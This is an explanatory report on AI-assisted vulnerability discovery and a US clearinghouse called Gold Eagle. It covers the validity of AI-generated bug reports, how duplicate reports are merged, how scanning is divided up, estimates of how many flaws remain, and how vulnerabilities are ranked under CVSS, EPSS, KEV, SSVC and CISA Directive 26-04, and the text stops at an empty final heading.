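At curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, the share of security reports confirmed as vulnerabilities has changed quickly. The project ended its cash rewards for reports in January 2026, after the share fell below 5%. By April it had recovered to about 16%, which still left about five in six reports unconfirmed, and by October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality". These figures come from *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Better models probably explain some of the recovery, but ending the rewards may have helped too. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had hoped that ending them would remove the incentive to send junk, and he later dated the improvement to the project's return to the reporting platform HackerOne without rewards, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning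 software maintainers in junk security reports*.

Liu and colleagues also ran the largest study of the subject, examining 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. One AI model labeled the reports, a second labeled them all again, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. The reports cover bugs of every kind, so the results apply only loosely to vulnerabilities.

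AI had visibly played a part in 3,000 of the reports and had itself discovered the bug in 396, nearly all of them in 2026. Maintainers had confirmed about 26% of those 396, rejected about 12% and left 62% without a clear verdict. About three quarters were therefore unconfirmed, although two thirds of those with a verdict were valid. The large undecided group may be the most relevant result for a clearinghouse, because someone still has to assess those reports.

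Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points per quarter. The undecided share also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026, perhaps partly because maintainers had had less time to deal with the newest reports.

Good presentation was a poor guide to validity. AI-involved reports were more complete than others, with fewer missing steps and clearer descriptions, but maintainers confirmed them at about the same rate. The odds that a report was valid were roughly twice as high when the reporter used AI to reproduce the fault, but barely changed when the reporter used it to write the report. AI-generated reproduction material also needed checking. In a small sample, maintainers rejected 24% of it, compared with 5% of other reproduction material.

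The researchers then submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs themselves. Before submitting each one, they reproduced the fault, checked the model's claims and made a person responsible for answering questions. Maintainers accepted 37 reports, rejected 2 and had yet to decide on 14. The trial was small, and the researchers knew exactly what maintainers disliked, but it suggests that careful preparation can eliminate most false reports before anyone else has to read them.

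Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how well models filter their own findings. They ran 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software twice each on one production codebase, whose flaws were not public at the time. Each model first searched for flaws, then judged its own findings in a separate session. Working proofs and reviewers from other model families settled which findings were real. Among the security findings the models kept, the share that proved false or remained unresolved ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%.

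More worryingly, the models also rejected real findings. The researchers rechecked 1,232 reports that 12 of the models had explicitly rejected, and found that 680 were real. Many of these repeated a flaw that the model had kept elsewhere. After allowing for the repeats, the models had discarded about one in ten real findings.

A low rate of false reports can hide this kind of loss. A version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest false-report rate of all, at 5.5%, but it discarded about 23% of the real flaws it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well on false reports, at 5.9%, and discarded only about 2%. If CISA ever publishes an accuracy figure for Gold Eagle, it should therefore cover the rejected reports as well as the accepted ones. (AI reviewers settled most of the verdicts in this study, and the codebase's maintainers might not agree with all of them.)

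Older evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 80% of the proofs submitted by most teams were correct, though one team's rate was 62%. Patches were less reliable, and for two teams fewer than a third were correct. These results are mostly useful as a baseline, because the flaws were mainly planted and today's models are far stronger. They also show that fully automated systems could already prove many of their findings a year before Gold Eagle.

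Reports have become more accurate, but this has not reduced the workload of the people who receive them. Participants in the CVE forum's survey described receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and identified triage as the main bottleneck. Polished reports that took longer to refute were replacing obvious junk. Researchers were fairly positive about automation, but open-source maintainers saw little reduction in manual work. These figures are rough, because the organizers called the survey a beta test and people with a backlog were probably more likely to attend. Daniel Larson of CISA said that validators rely on vendors' knowledge of their own products, and that overloaded vendors may not answer in time. Some flaws are in abandoned projects, which have no maintainers to ask.

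### Recognizing duplicates

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable, with enormous duplication", because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results suggest that using different tools would only partly reduce the duplication. Of the 265 security flaws that their models found, 227 were found by more than one model.

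Comparing titles is an unreliable way to spot duplicates because titles depend on what the reporter noticed. One person may write "program crashes on large image" and another "missing length check in header reader" for the same flaw. Two reports called "program crashes on large image" may also describe different flaws.

Automated tools often compare where the program crashed, which is more precise. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) explains that one team in DARPA's final used the source file and line number of the crash as a signature. However, a program may damage its own memory in one place and crash much later in another, so one flaw can produce several signatures. Two distinct flaws can also share a signature if both pass bad data to the same helper function and cause a crash at the same line. The team therefore gave pairs of crash reports to three language models and treated them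 as duplicates if at least two models agreed. *GPTrace* (2025) describes a related method, in which a language model turns each crash record into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and software groups the records whose numbers are close. This method was more accurate than earlier tools that compared crash records by fixed rules.

These methods try to detect a shared root cause, the underlying mistake in the code. Galea Curmi and Wilde first split any report that describes several flaws into separate claims. Software then uses the file, line, title and description to find possible matches on the list of known flaws, and a model decides whether the claim matches one of them or is new. Other models review the doubtful cases, and the researchers check the whole list for flaws that were wrongly merged or wrongly kept apart. They call this matching the hardest part of scaling up their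 study. A full audit reduced 84 groups of apparently new findings to 27 new flaws, and most of the other groups repeated flaws already on the list.

A practical test for whether two reports describe the same flaw is whether one patch fixes both. Suppose a maintainer has five proofs of concept for one library. Patch A stops proofs 1, 2 and 4, and patch B stops proofs 3 and 5, so the library probably has two flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that four of the seven teams in DARPA's final automated this idea by calculating the smallest set of patches that would stop every proof they had. The test is useful because it counts flaws by the patches the maintainer has to make, and because it relies on what the software does rather than on how the reporter described it.

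However, this method requires working proofs and at least one patch, which a clearinghouse seldom has when reports arrive. A poor patch can also distort the count. If the maintainer switches off a whole feature, that one change will stop the proofs of several unrelated flaws and make them look like duplicates. A patch that is too narrow can make duplicates look like separate flaws, and AI tools tend to write such patches. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) found that they often suppress the crash where it appears and leave the cause in place. Automated tests could not reliably tell these superficial repairs from real ones, but human experts noticed a difference. A person should therefore review the patch before it is used to count flaws.

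Sometimes many products make the same mistake without sharing code. In November 2026, several archive tools and other programs turned out to compare file names differently from Apple's file system, which let an attacker overwrite protected files. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) covers them in one public note, but the vendors issued their own patches and CVE identifiers. By the one-patch test these are separate vulnerabilities, even though it made sense to coordinate them together. A good database would list them separately and record that they were coordinated together.

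### When the sorting goes wrong

If a sorter treats reports of two distinct flaws as duplicates, the maintainer may fix one flaw and close both reports. The second flaw stays in the software, though its reporter may believe it has been fixed. An attacker who finds it has an advantage because the defenders have stopped looking for it.

Recording one flaw as two wastes effort, because two engineers investigate the same fault and may write incompatible patches. It can also be dangerous, because the two records may have different embargo dates, and publishing the first reveals the flaw while some vendors are still working on it.

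Missing a flaw is usually worse than wasting hours on a duplicate, which is a good reason to merge reports cautiously. *TianoForge* (2026), a system that sorts bug reports for a firmware project, merges reports only if they share a root cause in the same component, and keeps them apart when in doubt. A clearinghouse is under pressure to merge more freely, since maintainers want fewer reports and a large drop in numbers looks like success. To reduce the risk with little effort, the clearinghouse can keep every original report attached to the merged record, as Galea Curmi and Wilde do, so that an analyst can separate them later. It can also run each reporter's proof against the finished patch before closing the case.

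### An invented batch of 1,000 reports

As an invented example, suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports and 30% of them are false. The other 700 describe real flaws. If 280 flaws have one report each and 140 have three each, then 40% of those 700 reports are redundant, and the batch contains 420 unique real flaws.

A perfect validator and a perfect sorter would forward exactly 420 flaws. If the validator wrongly rejects 5% of real reports and checks all 1,000 reports before anyone merges them, it will reject about 35 real ones. Most flaws with three reports will survive because at least one of their reports will get through. Almost all the lost flaws will be among the 280 with a single report, about 14 of which will be lost.

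If the sorter merges duplicates first, the validator has only 720 items to check, assuming that the 300 false reports are all different. But the validator then checks each real flaw only once, and it wrongly rejects 5% of the 420, so 21 are lost.

| | Perfect validator | 5% error, validate first | 5% error, merge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 720 |
| Real flaws lost | 0 | 14 | 21 |
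| Unique real flaws passed on | 420 | 406 | 399 |

Merging first saves 280 checks but loses seven more flaws. The advantage of validating first depends on the errors being independent. If the validator misunderstands a flaw the same way each time, it will reject all three reports, and the loss will again be 21. The 5% error rate may also be optimistic. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured an average close to 10% when models judged their own findings. At 10%, the losses double to 28 flaws when validating first and 42 when merging first.

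The assumptions about incoming reports affect the total much more. If half the reports were false instead of 30%, with the same share of duplicates, the batch would contain only 300 unique flaws. Changes like that are easy to see in the statistics, but wrongly rejected flaws go unnoticed unless someone rechecks a sample of the rejections. The 14 or 21 flaws lost this way could include the most dangerous one in the batch.

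### Is the worry about false reports out of date?

Dan Lorenc of Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive in August that concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated". He and other experts said organizations had learned to use Mythos and similar models well and had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security had written shortly after the launch that validation and fixing "are still largely human work", and noted that even Anthropic relied on people to validate the flaws its models found. But she thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it validated and merged findings before they reached maintainers.

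The two are partly talking about different things. Lorenc is describing the quality of findings from skilled organizations with the best models, and the evidence mostly supports him on that. Curl's recovery, the 37 acceptances and 2 rejections of Liu and colleagues' own reports, and the false-report rates below 7% for some models suggest that a careful finder can now send mostly real flaws. But the average still lags well behind the best, and some models in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test had false-report rates above 30%.

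The public record in 2026 supported Moussouris's description of who does the checking. Liu and colleagues could identify AI use in only 3.4% of maintainers' replies that year. The real figure is probably higher, since maintainers may use AI without mentioning it, but most were clearly not leaving the decision to a model. This may soon change, because Galea Curmi and Wilde automated much of the process, including independent review and working proofs. Judging what counts as a risk in a particular product remains hard to automate.

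How much validation Gold Eagle needs to do depends on who sends the report. An AI developer that submits thousands of findings with working proofs has already done much of the validation, so the clearinghouse can put most of its effort into finding duplicates. A report from an unknown sender needs the full set of checks. GitHub, the code-hosting company, now requires a working proof of concept from everyone who reports a flaw in its products, and Gold Eagle could adopt the same rule to keep its queue short. However, the rule would exclude some real flaws. Three teams in DARPA's final wrote patches for suspected flaws that their systems could not trigger, because some flaws are easy to see in the code but very hard to demonstrate. Putting reports without a proof in a slower queue would be safer than refusing them.

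## Dividing up the scanning

Deconfliction is meant to keep people from doing the same work, whereas merging duplicate reports happens after the work is done. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the goal was to spread the country's vulnerability hunters and their AI tools across the widest possible range of code. The government has not published a description of how it would do this.

The executive order doesn't specify whose scanning the plan covers, though SecurityWeek took it to mean scanning by both agencies and companies. The White House phrase "coordinate scanning verifications" is ambiguous and doesn't clarify this either. If it means confirming that scans took place, the clearinghouse needs a record of who scanned what.

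### What a system could look like

In a simple arrangement, participants would share a list of software worth scanning. A participant would claim a project for a set time, perhaps two weeks, so that the others could choose something else. The claim would have to expire, or an organization that lost interest could keep others away from an important library. After the scan, the participant would record what it did and share the results, even if it found nothing, because an unsuccessful scan otherwise leaves no public trace.

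An entry like "scanned in October" would be nearly useless, since the code may have changed and nobody could tell how thorough the scan was. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a scan's results depend on computing and tools. The researchers had seven AI models search 12 core Windows programs for flaws without access to the source code. The strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, found 116 flaws, 43 of them in the last third of its computing budget. In a separate test, it found two thirds fewer flaws without its main analysis tool. A useful record would therefore include the exact version of the code, the files covered, the model and its version, the supporting tools and the amount of computing used.

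### What a repeated scan costs

Published costs from 2026 range from a few cents to several hundred dollars per scan. Kim and colleagues spent about $26,000 on 84 scans averaging a day each, or roughly $310 per scan. The average cost per scan was $8 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, and $816 for Claude Opus 5. The cost per distinct flaw ranged from $11 to $386, depending on the model. These figures exclude the cost of the test machines and of checking the reports.

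Smaller jobs cost much less. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) paid between 6 and 36 cents on average for each scan of a small JavaScript project. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. In that test, 18 attempts by GPT-5.5 cost $60.87, or about $3.40 each.

At these prices, most companies would hardly notice the computing cost of one unnecessary scan, but paying people to read the results probably costs more. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten inexpensive models could rediscover 95 flaws that the security company AISLE, which employs the researchers, had already found with AI. After the researchers merged duplicates, each model still left about three or four findings to review, on average, for every known flaw it rediscovered. The researchers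 did not check the other findings, so some of those may also have been real. If two organizations scan the same code, two analysts may review mostly the same findings and then write to the same maintainer.

Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that duplicate scanning takes up analyst time that could go toward fixing vulnerabilities. But he also said that finding them has not been the hard part "for a while now". If he is right, even eliminating all duplicate scanning would do little to ease the main bottleneck, except by freeing some analysts for other work.

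### Why one scan is not enough

AI scans vary from one run to the next, so scanning everything once would miss many flaws. In Simecek and colleagues' test, a single pass found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four. Using several models worked better than repeating one. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 of the 95 flaws for $128, while 12 passes split among three cheaper models found 70 for $66.

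Tal and colleagues got less encouraging results from repeating scans. They ran each of five model configurations five times on the same ten projects and compared the findings with those of a conventional scanner sold by Snyk, their employer. Of the 158 findings that were also on the conventional scanner's list, 134 appeared in all five of a configuration's runs, while 80 of the 161 other findings appeared in only one. At least one of those other findings was probably a real flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, but others were false alarms. Repeating the scans would mostly have added doubtful reports.

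The difference probably comes from the code. Tal and colleagues used small demonstration projects with many familiar kinds of flaw, which a model either recognizes or doesn't. Simecek and colleagues used flaws in mature software that people had reviewed for years, such as OpenSSL and curl. A second scan is therefore likely to be more valuable for heavily used, well-tested code, where a clearinghouse would also see the most duplication.

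Scanning with several models can still be expensive. Across Kim and colleagues' 84 scans, the seven models found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a Windows version nine months newer. GPT-6 Sol found at most 46 of these, for about $4,300. The other six models cost about $21,700 and added at least 24 more, so each additional flaw cost up to about $900. Adding just one cheap model might have been better value. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 70 for about $200, although Sol presumably found some of these too.

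A record that someone has examined a piece of code is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. Early in their searches, six models examined the function that contained one of the unfixed flaws, but none of them reported a flaw there. The seventh, GLM 5.3, found the flaw much later in its own search.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Repeated scans can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and tagging some animals, releasing them, and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives its simplest formula. Applied to two scans, it is:

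Estimated total = (flaws found by scan A × flaws found by scan B) ÷ flaws found by both

Suppose scan A finds 40 flaws in a library, scan B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B found half of A's flaws, which suggests that it catches about half of all the flaws in the library. Its 30 flaws would then be about half of the total, so the estimated total is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The scans have found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain.

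Such small numbers give only a rough estimate. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count betting markets, works through a standard correction for small samples and a formula for the margin of error. Applied to the invented library, the correction and formula give a total of about 60 flaws, with a 95% range from 50 to 70, so between zero and 20 could remain.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the scans are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a flaw A found than one A missed. If two scans by the same model return the same 40 flaws, the formula estimates a total of 40 × 40 ÷ 40 = 40, which implies that none are left to find, even if the library has hundreds more.

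The estimate is also too low if the same kinds of flaws are easy for both scans to find. Suppose a library has 100 flaws, half of them easy and half hard, and each scan finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each scan then finds 50 flaws, and on average the two share 34, 32 easy and 2 hard. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74. The scans have found 66 different flaws, so by this estimate about 8 remain, but the real number is 34.

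This weakness is well known. Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a program, treating each inspector's findings as one catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that the method fails in such inspections when the inspectors' lists are not independent. It also explains that the estimate always relies on an assumption that the data cannot test.

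AI scans are not independent. In one set of Simecek and colleagues' tests, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and all ten missed another 11. If the models had the same success rates but were fully independent, one would expect less than one flaw in either group. This may be partly because all ten used the same prompts and supporting software. But organizations that use different models may still have this problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which programs written by 12 models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. That study was about writing code, but models that make the same mistakes may well overlook the same mistakes too.

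Other errors make the estimate too high. If scan B in the first example also reported 10 false flaws, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80. A sorter that missed duplicates would also raise the estimate, because it would undercount the overlap. Deconfliction can do the same. If A and B deliberately search different halves of a library, they will share almost no findings, and the formula will give a number that is far too large, or no number if they share none.

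A clearinghouse that wanted these estimates would therefore have to arrange for some projects to be scanned twice. It could assign a sample of projects to two participants with different models and keep one's results from the other until both had finished. Once validators had removed false reports and merged duplicates, the estimate would be a rough minimum. Little overlap between the findings would be a good reason to keep looking, though even a large overlap wouldn't rule out more vulnerabilities.

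### How often separate searchers find the same flaw

Deconfliction saves the most effort when separate searchers would otherwise find the same flaws. Research from 2026 differs widely on how often that happens.

| Study | Who searched | Repeated finds |
|---|---|---|
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | 24 combinations of model and software, two runs each, on one codebase | More than one model found 227 of 265 flaws |
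| Simecek and colleagues | Ten inexpensive models, four runs each, with the relevant files pointed out | At least one model found 84 of 95 known flaws |
| *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* | Three models, three attempts at each flaw | The best model found 3 of 6 known flaws |
| Kim and colleagues | Seven models, one run each on 12 Windows programs | More than one model found 16 of 70 unfixed flaws |

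The share depends heavily on how many searchers there are and how much help they get. With dozens of runs on one codebase, most flaws turn up repeatedly. Simecek and colleagues also told their models which files to read, which was a big advantage. Kim and colleagues' low figure may be closer to what happens when a few organizations search very large programs without guidance. But it leaves out flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, which are probably the easiest for others to find.

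Kim and colleagues also compared what the models found in a December 2025 version of Windows with the fixes Microsoft released for it over the next nine months. The models found only 58 of the 228 repaired flaws on the researchers' list. However, of the models' 64 findings in the two most serious categories, 48 matched flaws Microsoft had already repaired. These counts include some flaws more than once because several models found them. At most 27 of the models' 248 findings could have come from fixes that were public before the models' training cutoffs, so memorization explains little of the match.

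Serious flaws therefore seem much more likely to be found by several parties than the overall figures suggest. This strengthens the case for coordination, since the most urgent duplicate reports are probably about serious flaws. It is also a reason to assign more than one scanner to every important program, because attackers may find the same flaws.

### Scanning outside the clearinghouse

Katie Moussouris doubts that Gold Eagle can do much about duplicate scanning. She told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the program will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting to maintainers directly. Because the program is voluntary, even a participating company could ignore someone else's claim.

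She does accept a narrower benefit. In July she wrote for Luta Security that participants might waste less AI computing on scanning the same targets. A month later, she told Cybersecurity Dive that a more "realistic win" would be to stop government agencies from repeating each other's scans. That seems easier to achieve, because the administration can instruct its own agencies but can only ask companies.

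Agencies that divide up their scans would save money even if most scanning took place outside the clearinghouse. Suppose ten agencies each plan to scan the same 500 programs at $300 per scan, for a total of $1.5 million. If they agree to scan each program only twice, with different models, they spend $300,000 and save $1.2 million. They would miss some flaws that the other eight scans might have found, but scans with similar models would probably have added relatively few.

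Maintainers would notice much less difference. If all ten agencies and 40 outsiders scanned a program and found the same flaw, its maintainer would receive 50 reports. If coordination reduced the number of agencies scanning it to two, the maintainer would still receive 42.

The agencies could spend the $1.2 million scanning 2,000 more programs twice each. How useful that would be depends on what outsiders have already scanned. If the agencies moved on to the next most popular open-source projects, they might repeat work that companies had done the month before. They would probably do better to choose software that gets less attention, such as specialist programs for water plants. Incoming reports and public CVE records would give the clearinghouse some idea of what outsiders had scanned, but would leave out scans that found nothing.

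## Ranking which vulnerabilities to fix first

Gold Eagle must rank vulnerabilities, but by early December 2026 neither Treasury nor CISA had published the rule it uses. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August, but that phrase doesn't specify which vulnerabilities should come first.

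The clearinghouse has to produce two rankings. A maintainer with 50 unrepaired flaws needs to know which patch to write first, and a hospital with 50 available patches needs to know which to install first. The usual ranking methods were mostly built for deciding what to install, and they work much less well for deciding what to repair.

### What good ranking could save

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck figures that Loupia reported in November. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) puts the share at about 1%. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the vulnerabilities from a year with 100,000 new ones.

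Suppose a hypothetical hospital group has 2,000 known flaws in its software and can fix 200 a month. If its software is typical, attackers will exploit 28 of them. Fixing the flaws in random order would fix about three of those 28 in the first month. A ranking that placed 80% of the 28 among the first 200 would fix about 22. With perfect foresight, the group would need only 28 urgent fixes, and the other 1,972 could wait for routine updates.

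Nobody can predict exactly which vulnerabilities will be exploited, and the 1.4% includes only exploitation that somebody noticed. Sources also disagree about the trend. According to the CVE Program, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence and Ray Carney of the security company Tenable both said at the CVE forum in July that published vulnerabilities were growing much faster than exploited ones. But VulnCheck found that the exploited share had stayed roughly steady while the total doubled, which would mean that the number of exploited vulnerabilities had roughly doubled too.

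Ranking also takes time. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer working out whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. About 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human reviewer. A company that writes its own software and releases it often may therefore do best to fix most flaws immediately, but a hospital that can restart its equipment only on a maintenance day doesn't have that option.

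### Severity and likelihood: CVSS and EPSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published version 4.0 in November 2023. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the software, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. It also reflects the potential damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data and systems. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is "high", and 9.0 or above is "critical".

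CVSS is useful for comparing how bad successful attacks would be, but the base score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. A flaw also gets the same base score on a server on the open internet as on one in a locked room. Version 4.0 has optional measures for known exploits and local conditions, but many organizations use only the base score. Carpenter writes that security teams usually start from CVSS and base their deadlines on it, such as 14 days for a critical flaw. So many flaws score 7 or higher that teams can still have a very long list to fix.

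The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. Version 4 of its model came out in March 2025. The model learns from past attacks which features tend to precede exploitation, such as published exploit code or a particular type of flaw. FIRST updates the scores daily. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each had a score of 2%, one would expect attackers to exploit about 20 of them within 30 days.

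EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, which CVSS leaves out, but not how much damage exploitation would do. A flaw with a 30% chance of exploitation may only let an attacker crash an unimportant program. The estimate also covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so an operator still has to work out its own exposure. Because the model is trained on detected attacks, it is probably worse at predicting a spy agency's quiet use of a flaw against a few targets.

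### Known exploitation: the KEV catalog

CISA's KEV catalog lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, rather than predicting which ones they will exploit. CISA created it in 2021, and by July 2026 it had more than 1,600 entries, according to Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs in Infosecurity Magazine. An entry requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear step that operators can take. Researchers and companies can nominate flaws through an online form, which CISA introduced to speed up reporting, according to MeriTalk.

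The catalog's main weakness is delay. Some delay is unavoidable, because attackers must exploit a flaw, and somebody must notice, before CISA can list it. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before CISA adds the flaw, though Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells access to a competing catalog. Entries also don't show whether a flaw was used in a single targeted attack or a worldwide campaign.

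The KEV catalog's record also suggests that ranking can achieve only so much. The catalog lists flaws that attackers are already using, which is one of the clearest signals that a flaw needs fixing. Yet organizations fully fixed only 26% of its vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA officials cited these figures from a Verizon report, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The trend is discouraging, even though "fully" is a strict standard that an organization can miss by overlooking one machine.

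### SSVC, a decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which SEI developed and CISA adapted, replaces the score with a short series of questions. The answers lead to an action. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, describes a version for organizations that run software, with four inputs:

- **Exploitation:** none known, a public proof of concept, or active attacks.
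- **Automatable:** whether attackers can reliably automate exploitation.
- **Technical impact:** partial or total control of the affected system.
- **Mission and well-being:** low, medium or high importance of the system to the organization's work.

SSVC has 36 possible combinations of answers, and each leads to "Track", "Attend" or "Act". Someone who disagrees with the result can see which answer caused it, which is much harder with a numerical score such as 7.8. SSVC also has separate decision trees for software suppliers and for coordinators such as CERT/CC, because a coordinator deciding whether to open a case needs different information from a hospital deciding what to patch. These trees are probably the closest existing model for ranking unpublished flaws.

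The method has drawbacks too. Somebody has to answer the questions for each flaw, and importance to the mission is a matter of judgment. The tree also sorts flaws into groups but doesn't rank them within each group, so an organization with 40 flaws marked "Act" still has to decide which to fix first.

Each part of SSVC has its own version number. In the tree that CISA uses for its latest directive, the automation question is at version 2.0.0 and the technical impact question is at 1.0.0, according to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

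### CISA's Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the order that created the clearinghouse, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, "Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk". It combines and updates two older directives, one on internet-accessible systems and one on the KEV catalog, as CISA (2026) explained in its announcement. Ranking now depends on four criteria, which CERT/CC's guide defines:

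- **Asset exposure:** whether untrusted people can reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet.
- **KEV status:** whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog.
- **Exploit automation:** whether attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing an attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.
- **Technical impact:** whether the attacker gains total control of the software, or all the information on the system, rather than something more limited.

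The four yes-or-no answers give 16 combinations, which reduce to a few rules.

| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In KEV and total control, plus public exposure, automation or both | 3 days, with a forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed and automatable, but only partial control | 3 days |
| Exposed, automatable and total control, but not in KEV | 3 days |
| In KEV, with at most one other criterion met | 14 days |
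| Exposed and either automatable or total control, but not in KEV | 14 days |
| Exposed only, or automatable on an unexposed machine, and not in KEV | 60 days |
| Total control only, or no criterion met | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

The ranking does not use CVSS scores. A flaw that gives an attacker total control can wait for the next upgrade if the machine is not exposed, attackers can't automate the exploit, and CISA has no record of exploitation. A policy based on severity alone might have put the same flaw near the top of the list. Every flaw in the KEV catalog has a deadline of 14 days or less.

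The forensic check matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance recommends saving the data in a machine's memory within the first 24 hours, since switching the machine off would erase it, and producing a report within 72 hours. The deadlines can also change with the circumstances. For example, an agency that disconnects a machine from the internet may get more time to patch it.

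CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds civilian agencies in the executive branch but exempts national security systems and certain systems run by the Department of War or the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, though CISA told agencies to review those contracts. Banks, hospitals and utilities don't have to follow the directive, but AFCEA reported that CISA "strongly encouraged" critical infrastructure operators and local governments to do so.

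Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that certifies cloud services, set the same date for new rules that it says meet or exceed the directive. Those rules have a grace period until 7 March 2027. CISA had begun to demand quick action before December. On Tuesday 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and that agencies had until Thursday to install the patches. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA also stopped publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities on 28 September as part of the same change in approach.

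#### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

CISA's Chris Butera said that at one large agency only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That leaves 39% with deadlines of 14 or 60 days. If the pattern is common, the directive could save agencies a lot of urgent work. (The 1% is similar to the share of flaws that attackers exploit, but the two figures measure different things, and some flaws in the three-day group have no record of exploitation.)

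Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and is now at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could keep up with them. Both men could be right, since 1% of a large agency's vulnerabilities may still be a lot of work. The deadlines are in calendar days, as Carpenter points out, so a warning on Friday may mean working through the weekend.

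Missing data is another problem. CISA says it publishes the answers on KEV status, automation and impact for every CVE. Garrity found in June that CISA's data covered only 45.8% of CVEs, so agencies would have to judge automation and impact themselves for the rest. VulnCheck sells the missing answers, so it has a financial interest in the gap, but Carpenter also writes that the data has not traditionally covered all CVEs. The National Vulnerability Database, which has cut back its own analysis, was due to begin including CISA's data on 17 June.

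FedRAMP has cloud providers assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This is the safer choice for a single flaw. If the flaw gives attackers total control of an exposed machine, the assumption shortens the directive's deadline from 14 days to three. But if an agency made this assumption for every flaw with missing data, the three-day group could become too large to help it decide what to fix first.

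*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (Wiley Rein, 2026) notes that CISA's guidance also doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. Both gaps matter a great deal to a clearinghouse that receives new findings.

#### Does Gold Eagle use these criteria?

No official has publicly said that the clearinghouse uses the directive's four criteria. CISA said that the directive reflected the priorities of Trump's order, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle's approach as in line with CISA's emphasis on risk, but neither statement confirms this. The criteria would be a natural choice, because CISA helps run Gold Eagle and already collects the information for three of them. However, the directive ranks patches for agencies to install, so it could cover only part of the clearinghouse's work.

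### Why unpublished flaws are hard to rank

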